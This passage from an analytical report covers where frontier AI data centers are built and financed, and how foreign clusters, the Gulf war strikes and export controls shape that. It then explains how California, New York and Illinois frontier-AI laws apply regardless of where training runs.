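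The buildings are financed with separate debt, about $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of IT power at five sites. Fluidstack, a cloud company, leases them from their developers and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. At Lake Mariner in New York State, Fluidstack's first lease runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options. If Fluidstack defaults, Google has promised either to pay the missed rent and take over the lease or to pay a termination fee. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. Lenders still charge 7.75% interest on the Lake Mariner debt, which Epoch attributes partly to the risk of construction delays.

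The debt per megawatt ranges from $7.7 million at one of the five sites to $13.3 million at two others. Developers also contribute different amounts of their own money, so the difference does not necessarily mean that lenders prefer some locations.

Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. But The Information, in an announcement for a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, says capital has become the main bottleneck. Both views can be right, because these companies rent out chips and have weaker finances than Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic could borrow on good terms because Google and Broadcom backed it. Epoch's evidence comes from deals that succeeded, and nobody has yet seen how the debt would perform if AI revenue fell.

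### Why lenders prefer a site with power

A lender has to consider what the building would be worth without its first tenant. Epoch AI points out that a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment is a scarce asset, unlike an empty field. Lake Mariner stands on the grounds of a former coal plant (Epoch AI, *Anthropic Lake Mariner*, 2026).

Recent changes of tenant support the lenders' reasoning, because they show that a half-empty data center in the United States can find a new user among several rich companies if its first one leaves. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft soon took the adjacent 900 MW site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 is another example.

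A lender abroad would probably have fewer such options. Fewer local companies rent hundreds of megawatts, and the chips may be harder to resell if the country is under American export controls. On a $38 billion campus with 1 GW of IT power, financed entirely by debt, each extra percentage point on the loan would add as much as $380 million to the first year's interest. In the earlier budget, electricity cost $480 million a year. If lenders charged 1.3 points more for a foreign site, the extra interest would cancel the advantage of free electricity there.

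### American money abroad, foreign money in America

SoftBank, which is based in Japan, and MGX, which is based in Abu Dhabi, have joined a venture to build AI campuses in the United States instead of in their home countries. They can profit from American AI companies without having the computers closer to home.

American companies also pay for computing in other countries. Epoch's June data list Microsoft as the user of a campus at Sines in Portugal, where the cloud company Nscale owns the chips. The campus had 32,000 H100e in April 2026, and Epoch projected 470,000 by September 2027. Oracle owned about 84,000 H100e at Batam in Indonesia. OpenAI plans to use a Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, where the Emirati company G42 will own the chips. Epoch projected 2 million H100e there by early 2028, more than Colossus 2 is due to have at completion.

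The foreign sites with American users are so far much smaller than the largest American campuses, but where the money comes from has little to do with this. Google could guarantee a lease in Portugal as easily as one in New York. Lenders would still need to believe that the site will get its power and chips on time and that another tenant would want it. Capital therefore strengthens the American advantage in power and customers more than it creates a separate advantage. Comparing interest rates on similar campuses in the United States and abroad would test this directly. The difference between Anthropic's two rates doesn't test it, because both apply to chips for an American buildout.

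### Campuses planned to 2028 and beyond

Epoch includes a planned site only if construction has begun and the project has a good chance of completion. The five largest sites in its November ranking are all American. The table also includes Shackelford, a Stargate site 20 km from Abilene, described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026).

| Campus | State | Main users | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
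|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Stargate Shackelford | Texas | OpenAI | 1,400 MW | 2028 |

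Epoch AI's past projections have often been too early. In June 2026 Epoch expected Prometheus to have a million H100e by 1 October, but its 2 October entry listed 536,000. It expected the last two of New Carlisle's first 18 buildings to open in June, then moved the date to October. Epoch's *Changelog* records a similar delay at Abilene, where the opening of the last two buildings moved from July to November. Colossus 2, however, reached 1.1 million H100e by about mid-June, slightly ahead of its projected date.

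Companies' targets can exceed what is under construction. Meta says that Hyperion will eventually reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) finds no concrete evidence of this at the Louisiana site, where the grid request is for 1.8 GW. The Stargate partners planned about 7 GW of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). In Epoch's data, Abilene was still their only American campus with working chips in June 2026.

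The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. If the record kept doubling at that rate from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW, the largest campus would have about 4.2 GW in May 2028, nearly twice the 2,263 MW that Fairwater Wisconsin is due to reach then. The sites under construction suggest slower growth, though a larger project could still appear. The record would have to double twice in the two years after Fairwater Wisconsin's completion to reach the 9 GW that Pilz and colleagues' trend implies for June 2030.

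Companies may find it easier to raise money for future data centers than to find sites for them. McKinsey estimates, according to Quartz, that companies will need to invest $5.2 trillion in data centers by 2030 to meet worldwide demand. Spread evenly over 2025 to 2030, that would be about $870 billion a year, not far above the spending expected for 2026. The locations of the largest campuses of 2030 are still open, since all the sites in the table should be finished by 2028. Epoch finds that the largest data centers can go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so a developer could choose a site for 2030 as late as 2028.

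## 2023 to 2026: large clusters outside the United States and concerns about their security

The largest AI campuses are in the United States, but a few foreign sites now have enough chips for a frontier training run. Far more foreign capacity has been announced but not built. In 2026, a war in the Persian Gulf and new American export rules made some of those plans less certain.

### Nusajaya and the rest of Johor

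DayOne Nusajaya is a campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that it had 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024, 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October 2026. Its IT power grew from 50 MW to 240 MW and then 473 MW. With 584,000 H100e, it would have about 40% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

The October figure is a projection. In early April the last four of the ten buildings looked mostly complete, and Epoch assumed they would take three months to finish and three more to reach full capacity. The January figure is firmer because it covers buildings that already looked complete and DayOne reported 390 MW in service across its Johor sites that month. Both figures depend on Epoch's guess that the newer buildings hold Nvidia's B300 chips. If the newer buildings had the same computing capacity per megawatt as the first two, 473 MW would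 provide only about 320,000 H100e.

DayOne rents out data center space, and Epoch lists the owner of the chips as unknown. According to the news site BeBeez, DayOne has worked with Oracle to serve ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. ByteDance is therefore a plausible user of Nusajaya, but DayOne could serve it from its other Johor sites instead.

At Abilene, 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips are equivalent to about 255,000 H100s. Nusajaya may therefore have had enough hardware for a training run like GPT-6 Astra's as early as January 2026, if one tenant could use nearly all of it on a single network. No developer appears to have named a model trained there.

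Fortune (2025) reported that Johor's growth began as overflow from Singapore, which stopped approving new data centers in 2019, and that Malaysia had cheap land and plenty of energy. According to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*, Johor passed 900 MW of data center capacity in about three years, whereas Singapore took 12 to 14 years to build as much. Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance and Tencent have a presence there. Local demand for AI chips is small, so Johor's clusters mostly depend on foreign customers.

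The state has a water shortage, so in 2025 officials told new applicants to give up liquid cooling or face rejection. The first of three new water supply facilities is not due until June 2027. American cloud companies are still expanding in Malaysia, and Microsoft and Google account for much of the next wave, according to Lee (2026), in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*.

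Official totals for Malaysia mix working data centers with future ones. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the trade minister counted 117 data centers with a maximum demand of about 23,500 MW. The 99 sites in Epoch's worldwide database together have 20,400 MW of total power, so most of the Malaysian figure must be power that data centers have reserved but do not yet use.

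### Chinese companies and Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia

The best-documented case of Chinese AI development abroad is a ByteDance plan that the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The chips would belong to Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company that had leased H100s to ByteDance there since February 2025. At Abilene's ratio of H100e per chip, the new cluster would have about 92,000 H100e, more than Huawei's largest known site in China.

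ByteDance's arrangement to use Blackwell GPUs through a Malaysian cloud operator was legal at the time because the chips would stay in Malaysia under another company's ownership. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

It is unclear how much of the Malaysian cluster Aolani built. The full cluster's hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, and Aolani was operating with about $100 million worth. Reuters could not immediately verify the plan (*China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*). ByteDance reportedly wanted the chips for AI research and development and to serve customers outside China. Research and development at a company like ByteDance almost certainly includes some training, but the reports do not connect the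 cluster to a particular model.

In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a data center training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of forbidden military uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

Smuggling gives Chinese developers the same chips at home. The Decoder cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek trained on thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which smugglers had taken from Southeast Asian data centers and shipped to China. If the report is right, the training took place in China.

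The November 2026 US rule on remote access threatens the legal route. ByteDance's planned cluster is more than a hundred times the size at which the rule requires a license. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that existing suppliers have 90 days to get a license, and that the rule also covers training a model that will go to a Chinese company. Some of ByteDance's computing could continue, because the rule exempts the recommendation software that social media companies use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

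On 24 November the United States also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and six related entities. Baxtel's *DayOne* directory page lists a very large Megaspeed project in Johor that bears the name of one of these entities, MSFusion. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialize. He spoke anonymously and days after the rule came out, so his estimate is an early guess.

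### Horinger and claims of larger Chinese sites

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is the site in China with the best public evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025. Two more buildings followed in May and August 2026, bringing the site to 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 MW. The colored traces that spinning cooling fans leave in satellite images helped Epoch tell that these buildings were operating.

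Horinger has about 5.5% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, based on Epoch AI's late November estimate for the American site. Epoch published a figure of 7% on 6 November, when its estimate for Colossus 2 was lower. Horinger's IT power is nearly 14% of Colossus 2's, a higher share because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same electricity. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. Epoch assumes that only 76% of Horinger's server racks are in use, based on a reported average for the area. If every rack were full, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100e.

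One report suggests that Horinger could grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch calls this phase unconfirmed. In August 2026, apart from the buildings that were nearly finished, only one was under construction. Epoch projects that the site will have 141,000 H100e of computing capacity in early 2028. Huawei's site at Wuhu uses more power than Horinger but has only about two thirds of its computing capacity.

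Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with one trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as untested. Even if it is true, the cluster was not especially large. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 equal 880,000 H100s. At that ratio, 50,000 chips equal about 29,000 H100s, slightly less than Nusajaya had at the end of 2024.

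Huawei's total output also limits how large a hidden site could be. Matching Colossus 2 would take all the chips Huawei makes in about 20 months at its 2026 rate. Huawei may not be able to sustain that rate, because its 2026 production depends on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory chips.

A much larger Chinese site would therefore need Nvidia chips. The Decoder reports that in January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. An H200 counts as one H100e, so a third of those chips in one place would exceed Horinger. But in February, according to Reuters, Nvidia had still not accepted the American conditions for selling them to ByteDance. McGuire warns in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that three million H200s could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centers, but the analysis gives no reason to think that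 such sites already exist.

### The Gulf projects

The United Arab Emirates has announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project that SiliconANGLE (2025) described at its launch as a partnership between OpenAI, G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) says the whole campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

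On 18 November 2026, Stargate UAE still had no working chips, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projected that the first two buildings would open in December with 200 MW and 253,000 H100 equivalents, but its latest satellite image was a year old. After that image was taken, an executive at a state-owned AI company said in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* that construction had continued throughout the war and that the first 200 MW was almost finished.

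A finished building may not mean that OpenAI will train there. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reported more than six months into the war that OpenAI had not signed a lease. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November on energy, investment and government services. Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI clearly still wants Emirati money and customers, and it can get both without training models in the country.

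Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, is state-backed. It plans more than 6 GW of data center capacity and says it is on schedule. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 6 GW would cost about $228 billion, so the first round would cover about 1% of that. Amazon and Microsoft also intend to open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026, and Microsoft is building a 200 MW site in Abu Dhabi.

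### Europe, India and Japan

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI. Most of that capacity is in the Nordic countries. The forecast projects that Europe will have about 2 GW of AI data centers by the end of 2026, less than twice the IT power of Colossus 2.

The forecast then rises to almost 21 GW by 2031, with more than a third of it in France and further gigawatt-scale plans in Portugal. It assumes that companies and governments will build most of what they have announced. The expansion is at an early stage. In April 2026, the Sines campus in Portugal had less than a tenth of the computing capacity that Epoch projects for September 2027.

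Europe 2031 lists three announced projects in India, one of 3 GW and two of 1 GW, and warns that multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States and Europe are riskier. Japan has plans for sites of several hundred megawatts. An executive at the property firm CBRE told Nikkei Asia that companies can no longer get both land and enough electricity near central Tokyo or Osaka. Large Japanese clusters will therefore have to go elsewhere in the country.

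| Site | Country | Chip owner | Operating | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | Unknown | 584,000 H100e, partly extrapolated | No further growth listed |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | Oracle | 84,000 H100e | No further growth listed |
| Huawei Horinger | China | Huawei | 81,000 H100e | 141,000 H100e in early 2028 |
| Sines | Portugal | Nscale | 32,000 H100e (April 2026) | 470,000 H100e by September 2027 |
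| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | Probably G42 | None on 18 November 2026 | 2,021,000 H100e in early 2028 |

According to Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam*, Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam had reached this size with only 72 MW because it has recent Nvidia chips. The site has slightly more computing capacity than Horinger with less than half the power.

No developer appears to have linked a frontier model to any site in the table. Chinese developers train strong models in China but seldom disclose the campus. Mistral Large, which was probably trained in Italy, is still the best European example. No developer could have trained a model at Stargate UAE by mid-November. Google's recent training runs are so hard to locate that nobody outside the company can rule out the use of sites outside the United States.

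### Stolen weights and host governments

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying for the training run, and even a trillion weights fit on a portable drive. Remote hackers can attack a site in Texas or Abu Dhabi without being near it. Location matters more for theft by insiders, such as technicians who handle the servers or administrators who control the accounts, because they are subject to local laws and employers.

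Running a finished model in a foreign data center exposes its weights to theft, just as training there does, because it puts a complete copy within reach of the site's staff. Training there as well adds some exposure, since thieves could also take unreleased models and the training software. A developer that worries enough about theft to keep training at home should have similar doubts about inference abroad.

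Unlike a thief, a host government can cut the electricity, stop the chips from leaving the country or order an operator to hand over data. G42, an Emirati company, will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE, so OpenAI would depend on both the local operator and the state. The Decoder reports that in 2024 American officials made G42 sell its stakes in ByteDance and other Chinese companies as a condition of keeping its access to Nvidia chips and receiving $1.5 billion from Microsoft. They feared that Chinese companies could use the chips through a partner, even if the chips never reached China.

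Host countries worry instead that foreign companies and governments could cut them off from AI models. Europe 2031 argues that they would hesitate to do this to a continent that owned a large share of the computers. Control over the computers makes a host country feel secure, but it also makes foreign tenants dependent on that country. An Emirati or French company that trains in the United States depends on it in the same way.

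### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

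Cloud companies design their services to survive the loss of a building. Amazon's region in the United Arab Emirates has three separate zones, and if one fails, the others take over its work. The Iranian strikes disabled two at once. They damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that Amazon had installed guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, so they could not protect against the strikes.

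The early reports underestimated the damage. AP described the disruption in March as localized and limited, but more than six months later over 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five at each. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently.

These were ordinary cloud facilities, and a training run would be vulnerable in a different way. Regular backups, with copies in another country, would preserve most of the work, but the developer would lose the use of the chips. Under the budget given earlier, a six-month outage at a site with 1 GW of IT power would waste about $3 billion in capital costs, even if every chip survived. A large AI campus is also an easier target than the buildings Iran hit. In the spring the Revolutionary Guards threatened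 several American technology companies by name, including Oracle and Nvidia, both partners in Stargate UAE.

The war has changed the design of Gulf projects more than it has stopped them. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had considered building underground and placing drone defenses near data centers. Zanon, citing Reuters, reports that planners have reworked the 5 GW campus into smaller, defended sites. Smaller sites limit the loss from one strike, but a developer would have to spread a very large training run across several of them.

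### Conditions attached to the chips

American chip licenses give Washington influence over foreign sites long after construction. Reported export agreements allow G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the Emirates, just enough to fill the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE at Abilene's ratio of chips to power. Epoch projects that the campus will have about 2 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. To reach that total with one more year's allowance, each additional chip would have to match nearly 18 H100s, or about nine if both companies have the full allowance. Nvidia's 2026 chips match about four on average. The license may therefore delay the campus more than construction does, unless Washington raises the limit.

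Conditions can also change after the chips are installed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November 2026 rule, a data center may need permission to give a Chinese company large-scale access to chips already installed there. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects with many Chinese customers, or no clear way to comply, could struggle to get funding. An American campus with American tenants avoids most of this uncertainty.

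### The case for American sites and the case for foreign ones

Aaron Bartnick, a White House technology official under President Biden, says in the Wall Street Journal article that the Gulf states offered "abundant capital, cheap energy and easy construction", but that the war has reversed much of the case for building there. He considers it a real risk to put infrastructure that must never go down in one of the world's most volatile regions. McGuire worries that exported chips would help Chinese companies build data centers around the world that compete with American ones. His argument is about who can use the chips, so it applies much more strongly to a Malaysian site that serves ByteDance than to one that serves Microsoft.

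Supporters of building in the Gulf answer that land, energy and state support are still available there, and that wars end. Some companies think adding defenses in the Gulf could be cheaper and faster than starting again somewhere less favorable. Europe 2031 argues for building in Europe, where data centers could reuse the large grid connections that remain at abandoned industrial areas in countries such as Germany and Poland. The forecast leaves open whether European sites would get power faster than other Western ones.

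The argument for building in the Gulf is much stronger if it rests on speed rather than cheap electricity. If a $38 billion campus with 1 GW of IT power has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed, the expected loss is $380 million a year, while halving the electricity price would save only $240 million a year. Opening a year earlier would avoid about $6 billion in idle capital, enough to offset a one-time risk of almost 16% of losing the campus. But the Gulf has not yet shown that it can open campuses quickly enough to justify the risk. Stargate UAE had no working chips 18 months after its partners announced it in May 2025, while Amazon took about 16 months to get from the first land clearing to seven working buildings in Indiana.

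### How much security decides

American companies said they chose Abilene, New Carlisle, Memphis and Atlanta for power, land and construction time. They did not cite protection from foreign spies or missiles. In 2025, several of them also signed up for projects in the Emirates, despite the country's proximity to Iran. Security therefore seems to have been a minor reason for the sites they chose in the United States.

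Governments have limited the choice of sites much more directly on security grounds. American export controls keep the best chips out of China and are the main reason ByteDance would want to rent them in Malaysia. Licenses also set how fast a Gulf campus can grow. In these cases officials decided which sites were possible, and companies then chose among them mostly by cost and speed.

OpenAI's unsigned lease comes closest to showing that danger changed an American developer's own decision. The timing is consistent with this, but OpenAI has not explained the delay, and it also dropped an expansion at Abilene, which was not under attack. As a tenant, it can wait because G42 would own the chips and bear most of the loss if they stood idle. Microsoft had already begun construction in Abu Dhabi and kept going. If OpenAI signs once the fighting ends, the war will have delayed the decision, but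 if it still declines to lease a finished and defended building, physical security will be a much more convincing explanation.

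## Which rules depend on location, and what happened when they tightened

The main American laws on frontier models mostly apply for reasons other than where the computers are. Developers and their allies often warn that strict rules will drive AI companies away, but moving the computers helps a developer only if a rule depends on their location.

### Three kinds of rule

A site rule applies to computers because of where they are. When Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, companies could avoid the ban by building in Malaysia. Zoning decisions, air permits and local taxes are also site rules. xAI's turbines in Memphis came under the county's permit rules, while those across the state line came under Mississippi's.

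A developer rule applies to the company that trains a model, wherever the training takes place. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, trained GPT-5.5 in Texas, but it has the same duties under SB 53 as if it had trained the model in California.

A market rule applies to a company because of where it offers its model to customers. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere. The act's preamble adds that its copyright duties apply regardless of where the model was trained. A company that moved a training run from Texas to Malaysia would still have to give European regulators the same documents.

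| What the developer does | Site rule | Developer rule | Market rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its computers away | No longer applies | Still applies | Still applies |
| Moves its headquarters away | Still applies | May no longer apply | Still applies |
| Stops offering the model there | Still applies | Usually still applies | No longer applies |

A rule on AI developers stops applying to a company that moves its headquarters only if the government has no other basis for regulating it, such as local staff or sales. American states have used sales to regulate out-of-state producers before. California, for example, bans the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, yet in 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's constitutional challenge to the ban.

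### What triggers the duties in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed comprehensive laws on frontier models, and all three use the same threshold. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If chips reach 40% of their peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100e passes the threshold in about 15 days:

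10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.26 million seconds

The operations count the same whether they are run in Texas or Malaysia. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) imposes duties on frontier developers that do not depend on where their computers are. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, and the definition does not mention California. A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must publish a report by the time it makes a new model available to others,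 and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

Read literally, SB 53 would cover a French company that trained a model in France and sold it only in Europe, but California could hardly enforce it there. According to a law firm article on JD Supra, the state will probably apply SB 53 to companies that sell AI products in California, just as it applies other laws to businesses with enough contact with the state. Under the broader interpretation in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the relevant state. In practice, that would include every major frontier developer in the world.

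New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Any one of the three is enough, so the law would apply if Anthropic did even part of the work of training or running a frontier model at Lake Mariner, its rented campus in New York. If Anthropic moved that work to Ontario, the law would no longer apply on that basis, but it would still apply if Anthropic offered the model to a bank in Manhattan, because it would be deploying the model in New York.

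Under New York's RAISE Act, where a model is developed matters only if nobody in the state can use it. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only in its California offices, the RAISE Act would not apply, but California's SB 53 would. The RAISE Act doesn't define "developed", so research done in a New York office might also count as development there, even if all the chips were elsewhere.

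Large developers covered by New York's RAISE Act must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the act. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois' SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the signing, says that from 2028 large frontier developers must publish a safety plan and hire an auditor, without mentioning location. It requires a disclosure statement only from those that develop, deploy or operate a model at least partly in Illinois. A developer that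 fails to file one owes up to $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

| Law | What makes it apply | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Having trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A frontier model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training a frontier model. Filing duty: developing, deploying or operating one at least partly in Illinois | January 2027 |

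Illinois' emergency management agency will administer SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The agency will mostly deal with companies whose chips are in other states, since Epoch AI's November list of the five largest data centers includes none in Illinois, New York or California. To avoid all three states' laws, a developer would have to give up customers in states with about a fifth of the American population, and probably leave California as well. A developer that moved a cluster abroad would still have nearly the same duties.

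### The relocation dispute over SB 1047

In 2024, California debated whether a stricter bill, SB 1047, would drive AI companies away. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers test their largest models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, which said Congress should regulate frontier models and warned that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI also quoted a letter written two weeks earlier by Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

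State Senator Wiener called the idea that companies would leave California a "tired argument" because the state's AI bill would still apply to businesses that served Californians from elsewhere (Fortune, 2024). He made the same point about any company doing business in the state (PYMNTS, *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*).

Wiener's answer rebuts the threat to incorporate elsewhere, because a company that registered in Nevada and kept selling in California would have paid for the move and gained nothing. It doesn't address Lofgren's other possibility, since a company can avoid a market rule by staying out of the market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Withholding the model from Europeans gave Meta no reason to move a training run.

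OpenAI's warning about engineers and entrepreneurs is harder to judge. People can leave a state because they dislike its policies or expect worse ones, even if leaving doesn't free their company from the law. But OpenAI did not threaten to move computers out of California, and its letter mentions data centers only as infrastructure that states can help build.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the dispute over whether it would drive developers out of California was never settled. If developers stay under SB 53, that doesn't show they would have stayed under SB 1047, which was stricter. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a very light touch and a focus on transparency.

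### Singapore's ban and the growth of Johor

Data center construction moved elsewhere after Singapore tightened its rules. The government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used a lot of land and electricity for a small country. By 2020, data centers used about 7% of Singapore's electricity, according to the trade ministry. The government ended the pause in January 2022 but let companies build very little. In July 2023 it awarded a total of about 80 MW to four applicants, one of them a consortium that included ByteDance. In 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 MW more.

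Across the strait in Johor, companies built more than 900 MW in about three years, and the Nusajaya campus alone is now several times as large as Singapore's 2023 award. The timing suggests the ban was only part of the reason. Nusajaya had just 50 MW at the end of 2024, nearly three years after the ban formally ended, and most of its growth came during the worldwide AI boom. Johor has cheap land and energy, so it would surely have some of its data centers even if Singapore had never paused approvals. However, Singapore's small quotas continued to push large projects elsewhere.

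Johor was also close enough to replace Singapore for ordinary cloud services, which need to be near their users. Pretraining doesn't, so a developer could have chosen a site from a much wider area. In that respect, training should be easier to move than most of what Singapore lost.

Singapore nearly banned large new sites, whereas most regulations only make them more expensive. A company that can't get permission at any price has to build elsewhere or give up, so Johor's growth is weak evidence of how companies respond to an extra cost of 5 or 10%.

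ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia is a closer parallel to frontier training. For ByteDance, the American export controls depended on location, because it could get around them by using Nvidia's chips in another country. The November 2026 rule on remote access closed this gap by applying according to where the customer has its headquarters. Washington could do this because it controls the supply of the chips, an advantage few other governments have.

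### Limits on grid connections in Dublin and central Ohio

Ireland restricted data centers by limiting their connections to the electricity grid. Data centers used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 21% in 2023, according to its Central Statistics Office. In 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to consider whether a proposed data center was in a congested area and could supply its own power. EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, then indicated that new data centers in Dublin were unlikely to be connected before 2028. In 2024 the local council refused Google permission for another data center in the west of the city, partly because the grid lacked capacity.

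Some data center developers responded by requesting gas connections to generate electricity on site. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that lets large new data centers connect to the grid if they provide generation or storage to match their demand. The Dublin sites mainly serve cloud customers, and no frontier model is known to have been trained there. A cloud company has some reason to wait for a connection in Dublin, because its services respond faster when they run near Irish and British users, but an AI developer can train a model wherever power is available.

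Central Ohio had a similar pause, and Meta built one of the largest AI campuses there anyway. The local utility, AEP Ohio, stopped accepting new data center requests in March 2023 because its transmission lines were running out of capacity. In July 2025 state regulators approved the tariff that charges large customers for capacity they reserve but don't use. Requests for power then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

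Many of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative, so the missing 17 GW did not necessarily move to another state or country. When a request costs little, a developer can file several for the same project and keep only the best, but the tariff made that expensive. Meta kept expanding Prometheus in New Albany and added power with on-site gas plants. A company that already owns land and buildings, as Meta did there, can get around a grid limit faster by adding generators than by developing a new site.

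### State tax exemptions

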